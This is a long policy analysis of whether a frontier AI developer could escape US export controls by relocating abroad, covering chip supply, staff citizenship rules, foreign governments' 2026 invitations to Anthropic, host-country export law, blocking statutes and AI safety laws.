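BIS can make a listing stricter by adding a footnote to it. For companies with certain footnotes, two sets of rules in section 734.9 extend the EAR to a much wider range of foreign-made goods. The rules apply when the company is the buyer or end user, or when the goods go into something it has ordered. Such a footnote could cut off the London developer's supply of foreign-made network switches as well as chips.

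Cloud computing is the main gap in the controls, and Chinese companies on the list reportedly rented Nvidia chips for years. The London developer might therefore be legally free to keep renting from a data centre that already had its chips. But few large cloud companies would want to add capacity for a customer that the US government had named as a threat, and a data centre that took delivery of new chips for the developer would need legal advice about who the end user was.

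Being based in an allied country would not protect the company from being put on the Entity List. In 2021 BIS listed NSO Group, an Israeli company, for supplying foreign governments with spyware used to target journalists, activists and others. But NSO is far smaller than a frontier AI developer and had few defenders, so its listing is weak evidence of how Britain would react if BIS listed one of Britain's largest companies.

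Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the best guide to the commercial damage. BIS listed it in 2019 and cut it off from most advanced foreign-made chips in 2020. Its revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021, though it had recovered most of the loss by 2024. Huawei had a huge home market, government support and its own chip designs. A London developer would have none of these on the same scale, and its products become obsolete faster than phones do. If it started with the same computing power as its competitors, and theirs doubled every year while its own stayed the same, it would have an eighth of theirs after three years.

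The developer could keep and use the chips it already had in Britain. They would be enough to run its existing models for some time and to do research on smaller ones, but probably not to stay at the frontier.

### Chinese chips, other designers and the Gulf

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most obvious alternative to American ones. By most estimates the Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,800. That is about four-fifths of the H100's TPP, but little more than a third of the B200's. A developer could make up some of the difference by using more chips, but this would take more electricity and more difficult engineering.

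Supply is a bigger problem. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Huawei has been trying to expand production since then, but Chinese developers would still get chips before a British company.

Buying Ascend chips would also conflict with US export law. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American technology, or had them made with American equipment, without the licence it needed. The EAR prohibit anyone in any country from buying or using an item subject to the EAR if they know it was made or supplied in violation of the rules. BIS could respond by putting the company on the Entity List, which would end its supply of Nvidia chips. Chinese chips are therefore realistic mainly for a company that has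 already lost access to American ones.

Switching to another chip designer would protect the London developer against a decision by Nvidia, but probably not against one by BIS. AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom are all American. Rebellions, a South Korean company, advertises a chip with roughly the computing power of an H100, and Samsung makes it in South Korea. But Samsung's factories contain American equipment, so the chip is very probably subject to the EAR too.

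The developer might instead design its own chip, which usually takes several years, and have TSMC make it. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. This presumption mostly matters to companies that make phone or car chips, since a frontier AI chip would be a controlled data centre chip anyway. TSMC could send the developer's chip to Britain without a licence, just as it can send an H100.

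The company's location still matters when it designs other chips. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a place where advanced chips require a licence. A developer in Singapore would find it harder than one in London to design, say, a networking chip for its data centres.

The Gulf states can offer cheap energy, land and money, but they can't offer chips without American permission. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The exemption for American-headquartered companies applies only to the five countries that BIS added, so an American developer needs a licence in the Gulf, just as a British one does.

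BIS does grant such licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is only about 7% of the number of B200s that would fill a one-gigawatt data centre. The US government would have to keep approving new deliveries as the chips aged.

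In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project in the Gulf. The Commerce Department said at the time that American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them. A developer that left San Francisco for Abu Dhabi to escape US control might therefore end up renting computing power from an American company, on chips exported under a US licence.

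## Staff, citizenship and technical know-how

A developer that found enough chips abroad would still need people who know how to train a model on them. The US deemed export rules restrict what a company may show its foreign employees in the United States, and section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restricts what American employees may work on abroad. Neither stops ordinary AI research today, but BIS could tighten both quickly.

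### Foreign employees in an American laboratory

An engineer in San Francisco who explains controlled code to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard makes a deemed export, even without sending a file.

Under the BIS rules, only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency counts, so a researcher who was born in Iran, became a Swedish citizen in 2015 and became a permanent resident of Canada in 2020 is treated as Canadian. The State Department's arms rules are stricter. Boston College explains that, under those rules, releasing controlled information to a person is an export to every country where that person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, so Iran would count as well.

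The exemption for green card holders also covers refugees and people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, but not students or workers on temporary visas. US law limits how many employment green cards go to people born in any one country, so an engineer born in India can remain a foreign person for more than a decade while waiting for one, whereas an engineer born in Britain and hired on the same day gets one in a few years.

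BIS has usually tried not to separate companies from their own staff. Its main licence requirements for advanced chips do not apply to deemed exports, according to the June 2026 text of *Regional stability* in eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. When BIS restricted quantum computing and some advanced chipmaking technology in September 2024, it exempted most of the affected companies' existing employees. The June letter broke sharply with this practice. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

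Suppose BIS again required a licence for a model's weights and source code, and three engineers in a team of ten were on work visas. Until the licences arrived, those three could not open the weights, read the code or join a meeting where colleagues explained either. Managers would have to restrict access to files and chat channels by immigration status. They would also have to schedule night shifts that way, because if a training run failed while one of the three was on call, someone else would have to deal with it.

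The restriction could extend further if BIS treated using a model as an export. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure could need licences. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* raises the same problem for customers, whose foreign staff might use a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent. A laboratory whose engineers write code with their own model would have this problem in nearly every team.

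The company couldn't solve this problem by hiring only US citizens, because federal law forbids most employers to reject refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders over their citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle government claims that its export compliance checks discriminated against some non-citizen workers.

Moving abroad would help with new work. If the company trained a model from scratch in London, the weights would probably be outside the EAR, and a Chinese engineer there could open them without a US licence. But if BIS controlled the old American weights again, showing them to an Indian engineer in London would be a deemed reexport to India, unless one of the exemptions for regular employees applied.

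### What Americans may not do abroad

For individuals, "US person" means citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, wherever they are, and anyone else while in the United States. A green card holder is therefore exempt from the deemed export rules in San Francisco but bound by section 744.6 in London. A British engineer on a work visa is subject to the deemed export rules in San Francisco but is no longer bound by section 744.6 after moving to London.

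Section 744.6 bars US persons from supporting certain activities without a licence. The August 2026 text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere, missiles and nuclear explosives in specified countries, and factories for certain chemical weapons ingredients. It also covers military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Separate provisions restrict shipping or servicing equipment and materials for advanced chip factories owned by Chinese companies.

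"Support" includes any job or service that the person knows may assist one of these activities, even if nothing involved is subject to the EAR. Under the EAR, a person who is aware of a high probability "knows", but somebody who merely realises that a bad customer might exist does not. For Americans at a relocated developer, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Work | Licence needed under section 744.6? |
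|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model for public sale | No |
| Adapting a model for a French bank | No |
| Adapting a model for British military intelligence | No, but the State Department's arms rules may require permission |
| Adapting a model for Chinese military intelligence | Yes, and BIS presumes that it should refuse |
| Helping anyone design a biological weapon | Yes |
| Servicing foreign-made equipment at an advanced Chinese chip factory | Not if the employer is headquartered in London, but yes if it is headquartered in Abu Dhabi |

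Ordinary AI research for a London company is therefore not covered. An employee could be covered, however, if they learned from the company's abuse reports that a Chinese military intelligence unit was a customer and kept improving the service for that unit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can widen the restrictions without a new statute by informing US persons, individually or through a published notice, that they need a licence because some activity "could involve" prohibited support. That support must still be linked to an activity that Congress has listed. When BIS put the Export Control Reform Act's restrictions on US persons into its regulations in 2021, the list covered weapons of mass destruction, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress extended the last item to foreign military, security and intelligence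 services generally. BIS proposed rules using this wider power in July 2024, but had not amended section 744.6 to match by August 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has already made the argument that would connect AI research to this list. In its November chip rule, it wrote that advanced models could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction". In May 2025 it had warned Americans that they might need a licence to help train models for Chinese companies if they knew the models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. The argument would be much harder to make about a commercial laboratory in London. A contract with the British armed forces would make it easier, because the 2022 amendment isn't limited to hostile countries.

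Americans could escape such a rule by giving up their citizenship, but this is expensive for wealthy employees. People worth more than $2 million generally owe tax on unrealised gains above roughly $900,000 when they renounce. An early engineer with $20 million of gains in company shares would owe about $4.5 million.

### The withdrawal from Chinese chip companies in 2022

BIS used section 744.6 this way in the chip controls it released on 7 October 2022, which required US persons to get a licence to ship or service even foreign-made items for advanced chip factories in China. This requirement took effect on 12 October, so people had five days, including a weekend, to work out whether their jobs were still legal.

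Many companies acted before they had an answer. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, reportedly told its American engineers to stop development work at once.

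The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. No reliable public count exists of how many people left. Some probably stayed in jobs the rule didn't cover, and at least one prominent executive changed nationality. Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, but the annual report AMEC published in 2025 listed Yin as Chinese.

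BIS never barred Americans from all work for Chinese chip companies, and it later narrowed the rule. The current version exempts clerical work. It also exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or about 45 friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. ASML's American engineers therefore no longer need a licence under these provisions, although the equipment may need one.

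The withdrawal was fast because each employee risked prison and employers' lawyers preferred to halt work before studying the rule closely. Chinese chipmaking continued, and less than a year later Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But most of SMIC's engineers were not American, whereas a laboratory that had just moved from San Francisco would depend heavily on Americans, and a similar rule could empty its most important teams within a week.

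### Where AI researchers come from

How much either kind of rule would hurt depends on the staff's citizenship, which leading laboratories don't generally publish. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "the foreign-born share of technical staff runs up to 70 percent" at the leading laboratories, but they name no source. In the same sentence, they credit the research group MacroPolo with a different figure, that more than two-thirds of top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad.

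MacroPolo did not count laboratory employees. It sampled the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for their origin. Its "top-tier" group is roughly the best fifth of the field:

| Top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
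| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Of those working in the United States, took their first degree elsewhere | 69% | 63% |

The "more than two-thirds" figure matches the 2019 data, but by 2022 the share had fallen slightly below two-thirds. The 2022 figures are four years old, and they do not directly measure birthplace or citizenship. For example, the table counts someone who was born in Mumbai and studied at Stanford as American.

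The 70% claim is still plausible. The National Foundation for American Policy found in 2023 that international students made up about 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities, where laboratories recruit. Of the 44 people on a leaked list of Meta's superintelligence team that circulated in July 2025, 75% were reportedly first-generation immigrants. But graduate students aren't employees, and the list covered one unusual team.

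Foreign-born people include naturalised citizens and green card holders, whom the deemed export rules exempt. So even if the figure is right, it doesn't prove Graylin and Rosenwasser's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of a laboratory's engineers. If 700 of a laboratory's 1,000 technical staff were born abroad and 400 of those had since become citizens or permanent residents, the ban would cover 300, which would still be enough to disrupt almost every project. The 400 would also be US persons, so a rule on Americans abroad would cover both them and the 300 born in the United States.

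### What an engineer can take

Export rules can't stop someone who resigns and moves to London from taking their skill and experience with them. BIS's definition of a release included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" until 2016, when BIS removed those words. Travelling abroad with knowledge in your head isn't an export, although explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague once you arrive still is.

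US export controls cover little of what an AI engineer knows. Published papers and general scientific principles are outside the EAR, and most unpublished methods for training a model are not on the control list, so an engineer can usually discuss them in London without a licence. Knowledge of how to design or make advanced chips is more likely to be controlled, though mainly for China and other restricted destinations.

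The former employer is the bigger obstacle, because trade secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, including information an employee has memorised:

| What the engineer takes to London | US export licence today | Former employer's rights |
|---|---|---|
| General skill and experience | Not needed | None |
| Published papers and open-source code | Not needed | Only those in the code's licence |
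| A memorised, unpublished training method | Usually not needed | Can sue if the engineer uses or discloses it |
| Private code, notes or model weights | Usually not needed | Can sue, and the engineer may be prosecuted for theft |

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. An engineer who only remembers roughly what worked faces much less legal risk than one who copies files, partly because it is hard to prove where an idea came from. California also does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so engineers there can usually join a competitor immediately.

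Trade secret law does not stop a whole company from moving, because the company owns the secrets and can let its London staff use them. The law matters most to founders who resign and start a new company abroad. They would have to leave the code behind and avoid rebuilding it too closely from memory.

A small group can still use its memory and skill to recreate a frontier laboratory without its old employer's files. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their first public model, Claude, in March 2023. But they did this in San Francisco, with American investors and American cloud computing, so their example does not show that a group could do the same in another country.

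### Whether staff would follow

The United States does not normally stop its citizens from leaving, whereas China has restricted the travel of some AI founders. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that the State Department could revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad, because of the damage to national security. Using that power against engineers who took jobs in London would be a drastic step, so the company's main problem would be persuading them to go.

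AI researchers can be very loyal to their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. But Microsoft had promised them jobs, and they would not have had to move house or find new schools for their children.

The record of compulsory moves is much worse. When the US Bureau of Land Management moved its headquarters staff from Washington to the western states in 2019 and 2020, only 41 of the 328 people affected relocated, and the rest retired or found other jobs. A laboratory could offer its staff far more money than the bureau did, but they would also have better alternatives, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all recruit in the San Francisco area and would approach them as soon as the move was announced.

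Visa rules would give foreign employees reasons both to move and to stay. H-1B workers who refused to move and lost their jobs would normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Those who moved might struggle to return. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for one year. Green card holders risk losing their status if they settle abroad, and a re-entry permit usually protects it for only two years. Indian engineers who have already waited years for a green card would also have a strong reason to stay.

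Britain would be fairly easy to enter. A developer could sponsor staff for Skilled Worker visas, whose usual minimum salary of £41,700 is far below what AI researchers earn. Leading researchers could apply for a Global Talent visa without a sponsor. Their partners could normally work too, whereas the spouse of an H-1B worker in the US often can't until the green card application is well advanced. Switzerland would be harder, because it limits new work permits for most people from outside Europe to 8,500 a year.

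London salaries are generally lower than Californian ones, but a company that wanted its staff to move could keep paying them at Californian rates. The top rate of tax on earnings is 47% in London, including national insurance, and slightly over 50% in California. American citizens who moved would have to file tax returns in both countries.

Family and professional ties are harder to replace, and researchers' stated intentions don't reliably predict how many will leave. In a Nature poll in March 2025, about three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who responded said they were considering leaving the United States. But of 100 leading Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite years of political tension and visa trouble.

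A developer that ordered all its staff to move to London would therefore probably lose a large share of its best people to competitors. It would do better to let employees transfer voluntarily and to hire new staff abroad, as multinational companies do when they can't get enough US visas. The economist Britta Glennon found that these companies hired about 0.4 people at foreign affiliates for each H-1B application the US government rejected, and that the most international of them hired about 0.9. A company that grew this way could have most of its researchers outside the United States after several years without asking anyone to leave San Francisco.

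## Offers from other countries, their own rules, and threats to leave

A developer that grew abroad gradually would need a host government willing to provide visas, electricity and some political protection. In 2026 politicians in London, Berlin and Vienna invited Anthropic to expand in Europe or move there. Most offered little more than encouragement. A company that accepted would come under the host country's export law and would still have most of its existing safety duties.

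### Invitations to Anthropic

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Dario Amodei in March, just after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Khan promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, he asked only that Anthropic "grow its footprint" in the city. The letter was symbolic, because a mayor of London has no power over corporate tax, work visas or export licences.

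Matthias Mieves, a digital policy spokesperson for the junior party in Germany's coalition, wrote a letter urging the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission to offer Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich. The letter, described in DW's *AI* (2026), also asked them to bring together European investors, including pension funds, and guarantee to work with the company in future. Mieves told DW that the plan would probably fail.

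Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, called moving Anthropic to Europe a very nice idea but unrealistic. Abbou pointed out that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main investors and that the company depends on American cloud services, so a move might endanger its contracts and funding. The sums involved are also very large for Europe, as Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May, more than Europe's venture capital for all of 2025. Abbou preferred a joint laboratory in Europe that would persuade European researchers to stay.

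The British government made the most practical proposals. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that officials at the science and technology department drew up options in the spring, ranging from a bigger London office to a dual listing, in which a company's shares trade on two stock exchanges. One person familiar with the proposals called a dual listing "the dream". The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the options to Amodei in May.

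Britain secured a larger Anthropic office but apparently not a dual listing, which would have left the company's headquarters in San Francisco anyway. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* describes new premises in central London with room for 800 people, four times Anthropic's staff in the city at the time. As it prepared for a Nasdaq offering, Anthropic appointed the investment platform RetailBook to reach British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warned that other American companies might now decide against listing in London too.

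Austria used the strongest language. On 28 June its government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology. Pröll proposed exploring Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the European Union and suggested that the bloc could offer it investment, customers, predictable law and compatible values. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that Pröll did not explain how to do this and expected people to doubt that it was possible.

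The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* notes that the letter asked only for a review, and predicts that the Commission will not act on it. The Commerce Department lifted the export order two days after the letter came out, which removed the immediate reason for the letter.

Other European leaders sought access to the models. The European Commission said that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). In Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026), Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". President Macron of France met Amodei and other executives at the G7 summit to discuss releasing advanced models through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way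 Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. The US government would still have been able to cut off those partners' access.

Canada had been courting AI investment before the order. Its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, told Fortune (2025) that people were "looking for stability" and that investors wanted less exposure to the United States. But Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the June order by calling for Canada to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026), not by inviting Anthropic to move.

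Anthropic has nevertheless been planning data centres in Canada. Hemmadi (2026), in *Anthropic wants to add ‘gigawatts’ of AI compute in Canada*, found job advertisements for staff to lead their development, starting in Alberta. In October the company also opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation. The announcement gave no investment figure or headcount (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

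Gulf states have invested in Anthropic but have not publicly offered it a new home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, joined the May funding round, and Qatar's sovereign fund is also an investor. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the region, partly for national security reasons. A developer that moved there would need US licences for its chips and would face a physical risk that London doesn't have. According to the Washington Institute, Iran struck energy and digital infrastructure in the Gulf, including data centres, during this year's war.

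None of these governments is known to have offered Anthropic a specific sum, a tax rate or a new law in return for moving its headquarters. The offers that led to results were for offices and data centres, which Anthropic could accept while remaining an American company.

### Britain's request for an exemption

The government of Britain, one of the closest US allies, spent the weekend after the June order asking the White House to restore British access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that happening (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

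City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials said they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for particular allies. They reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models while the government assessed them, and had not meant to target Britain. If so, a British exemption would have defeated the purpose, because Anthropic could then have resumed selling the models in a large market.

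The administration negotiated with Anthropic instead. Trump told reporters at the G7 summit on 17 June that the talks were "going fine" (Holland, 2026, *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are 'going fine'*). The partial exemption of 26 June covered named organisations and their staff, not countries. Britain got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else.

An ally therefore had little influence over a model that an American company ran under American law. This is weaker evidence about what Britain could do for a developer based in London. In June the British government had nothing to withhold, because the company, its managers and most of its servers were in the United States. If they had been in Britain, US officials would have needed British help to seize a server or arrest an executive, and British ministers could have asked for something in return. But the ministers still couldn't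 have made the US government license the next shipment of chips.

A host's politics can also change quickly. Keir Starmer's government drew up the spring proposals and asked for the exemption, but by 21 July Andy Burnham was prime minister. Koopman (2026), in *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet*, reports that Burnham promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to the Cabinet. This suggests some continuity. But a company that moved its headquarters would rely on many future governments, most led by people it had never dealt with.

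### Commentators who want AI companies to move

*If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, written by the libertarian Thomas Knapp and published by The Garrison Center, makes the most direct case for leaving the United States. Knapp argues that AI models are code and code is speech, so the June order violated the First Amendment. Knapp doesn't trust Congress or the courts to protect AI companies, and therefore advises them to move their legal home and operations abroad. They should look, Knapp says, for a government that promises not to interfere with them in return for investment in infrastructure and a reasonable tax rate.

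The legal part of the argument relies on the Bernstein encryption case, whose appeal ruling the court later withdrew. The practical part does not depend on that case, and Knapp is right that a rich company could bargain for good terms. But a host country can promise only that it won't interfere. Its promise would not change the American origin of the company's weights or get the company any chips. In Britain the promise might not last, because Parliament can repeal any earlier law.

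Knapp also assumes that AI companies want governments to leave them alone. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Wants Governments to Stop 'Catastrophic' AI Models Before They Are Deployed* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic repeated Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, so a country that promised not to interfere would be an odd choice for the company.

An online petition from June, *Invite Anthropic to relocate legal headquarters to Europe*, takes a friendlier approach, arguing that Europe and Anthropic share values and that the idea is no stranger than colonising Mars. But moving the legal headquarters to Vienna is the change that would help least, because the weights would stay in the United States, where the June order would still have applied to them.

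The Decoder argues that Anthropic would probably refuse such invitations because the company is more patriotic than Europeans tend to assume and because President Trump might retaliate. It argues that Europe still has some leverage, since American developers may need revenue from European customers to pay for their next models. Europe would have this leverage even if no developer moved there.

### The host's own export controls

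A developer that moved to London or Vienna would still have to follow export law, because Britain and the European Union both control goods, software and technology with military uses. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, emailing listed technology to someone outside the bloc is an export, and so is making it available to them online. National authorities issue the licences. British law is similar because Britain kept most of the EU system when it left.

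The British and EU systems are less restrictive than the American one in some ways. Neither has a general deemed export rule, so a company in London can normally show controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the same office without an export licence. Neither has a general control-list entry for model weights. Most trade within the EU needs no licence, so a developer in Vienna could usually send even listed technology to Paris without one.

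But British and EU officials can impose a licence requirement on an unlisted item by informing the exporter. The main grounds are that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Britain also applies its military end-use control to China. This method is much like the letter that Anthropic received, although officials would struggle to use these grounds to cut off every foreign customer at once. To control exports more broadly, British ministers could add model weights to the list by secondary legislation, and an EU country could adopt a national control on grounds of public security.

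The British government could also stop the developer from selling its technology, so moving from San Francisco to Britain would subject it to a veto similar to the one it was trying to escape. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block foreign purchases of companies and of assets such as intellectual property. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

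Britain and the EU coordinate their control lists with the United States. For decades they did so mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on lists by consensus. Russia is a member and can block changes, so since 2022 smaller groups of allies have increasingly adopted matching controls on their own. Britain did this for some quantum and chipmaking technology in April 2024, and the EU updated its list similarly in November 2025. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewarded such alignment by exempting exports to countries with equivalent controls from some new licence requirements.

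US officials can also ask an ally to refuse a licence. The Dutch company ASML had a licence to send one of its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019, and ASML never delivered the machine. ASML has been Dutch since its foundation, so its case is discouraging for a developer that hopes a European headquarters will protect its sales to China.

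Moving to Britain would therefore usually add a second set of rules. If the developer sent its American-trained weights from London to a customer in Singapore, it would have to check both US reexport rules and British export law. It would have to train a model outside the United States to have a hope of dealing only with British officials.

### Blocking laws

Some governments have laws that forbid their companies to obey certain foreign orders. The best known, the EU Blocking Statute of 1996, bans EU companies from complying with the US laws listed in its annex, stops EU courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for the damage those laws cause them.

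The annex lists US sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) or the Export Control Reform Act, so the statute would not have protected a developer in Vienna from the June order. The European Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But adding the whole EAR would forbid European companies from following US controls that their own governments often support, such as those on Russia. Listing only the controls on AI models would be more realistic.

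Even then the statute might harm the developer more than it helped. As an EU company, the developer would break EU law if it obeyed the US order and US law if it didn't. The Commission can exempt a company from the statute if it would otherwise suffer serious damage, but an exempted developer would still be obeying the US order, as it would have without the statute.

The statute would be more useful against European suppliers. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Telekom Deutschland and Bank Melli, an Iranian bank whose phone and internet contracts the company had ended. It held that the ban on complying with listed laws applies even if no US official has ordered the company to act. If there is evidence that a company cut off a customer to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason. However, judges must consider whether reinstating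 the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. If the EU had listed the relevant US controls, a developer in Vienna could use this ruling against a European cloud company that dropped it, but it still could not use the statute to make Nvidia ship a chip from Taiwan.

Experience with Iran suggests that large companies fear US penalties more than European ones. In August 2018, the EU added the revived US sanctions on Iran to the annex of its blocking statute, which bars EU companies from complying with the sanctions it lists. The French oil company Total still abandoned its Iranian gas project that month. It had said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. A frontier developer with American customers, investors and chips would be at least as exposed to US penalties.

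Britain kept a version of the EU's blocking statute after Brexit and also has a more flexible law of its own, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Under the Act, a minister can forbid companies doing business in Britain to comply with a foreign trade measure that applies outside the foreign country's territory and threatens British trading interests. The measure doesn't have to be on a fixed list.

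In the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, Margaret Thatcher's government used the act to order the Scottish engineering company John Brown to deliver turbines containing American parts. When the company shipped them, the US government cut it off from American oil and gas equipment. President Reagan lifted the controls two months later, after several allies had jointly resisted them. Blocking laws can evidently help a government fight such a dispute, but a developer that lost its chip supply might not be able to wait for the result.

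### Safety rules that follow the customers

Moving the headquarters has even less effect on which AI safety rules a company must follow, because lawmakers usually apply these rules to any company that serves their market. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The company must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law.

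Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Its developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

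A developer that moved to the EU would no longer have to appoint an authorised representative there to deal with regulators, a small obligation for companies based outside the bloc. It could escape the EU's other obligations only by withdrawing its models from a market of 450 million people.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns.

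SB 53's definition of a developer does not mention headquarters. A company that moved to London but kept millions of Californian users would probably still have to comply, although it might argue that California cannot regulate training in Norway. A 2023 Supreme Court decision gives the state some support. The court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. But that case concerned domestic trade, and judges can be stricter when a state law affects foreign commerce.

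| Duty | What triggers it | After a move to London | After a move to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | Still applies | Still applies |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Being established outside the EU | Still applies | Ends |
| SB 53 reports and risk plan | Training a frontier model | Probably still applies | Probably still applies |

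The table assumes that the company keeps its customers in California and the EU.

SB 53 would be a poor reason to move. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of moving a frontier developer. A company that dislikes the law could more cheaply support the federal campaign against it. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

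### Threats to leave

A company can threaten to leave without paying to move. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He was threatening to leave a market, not to move OpenAI's headquarters, which were already in San Francisco.

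Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, accused Altman of attempting blackmail. Two days after the original remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

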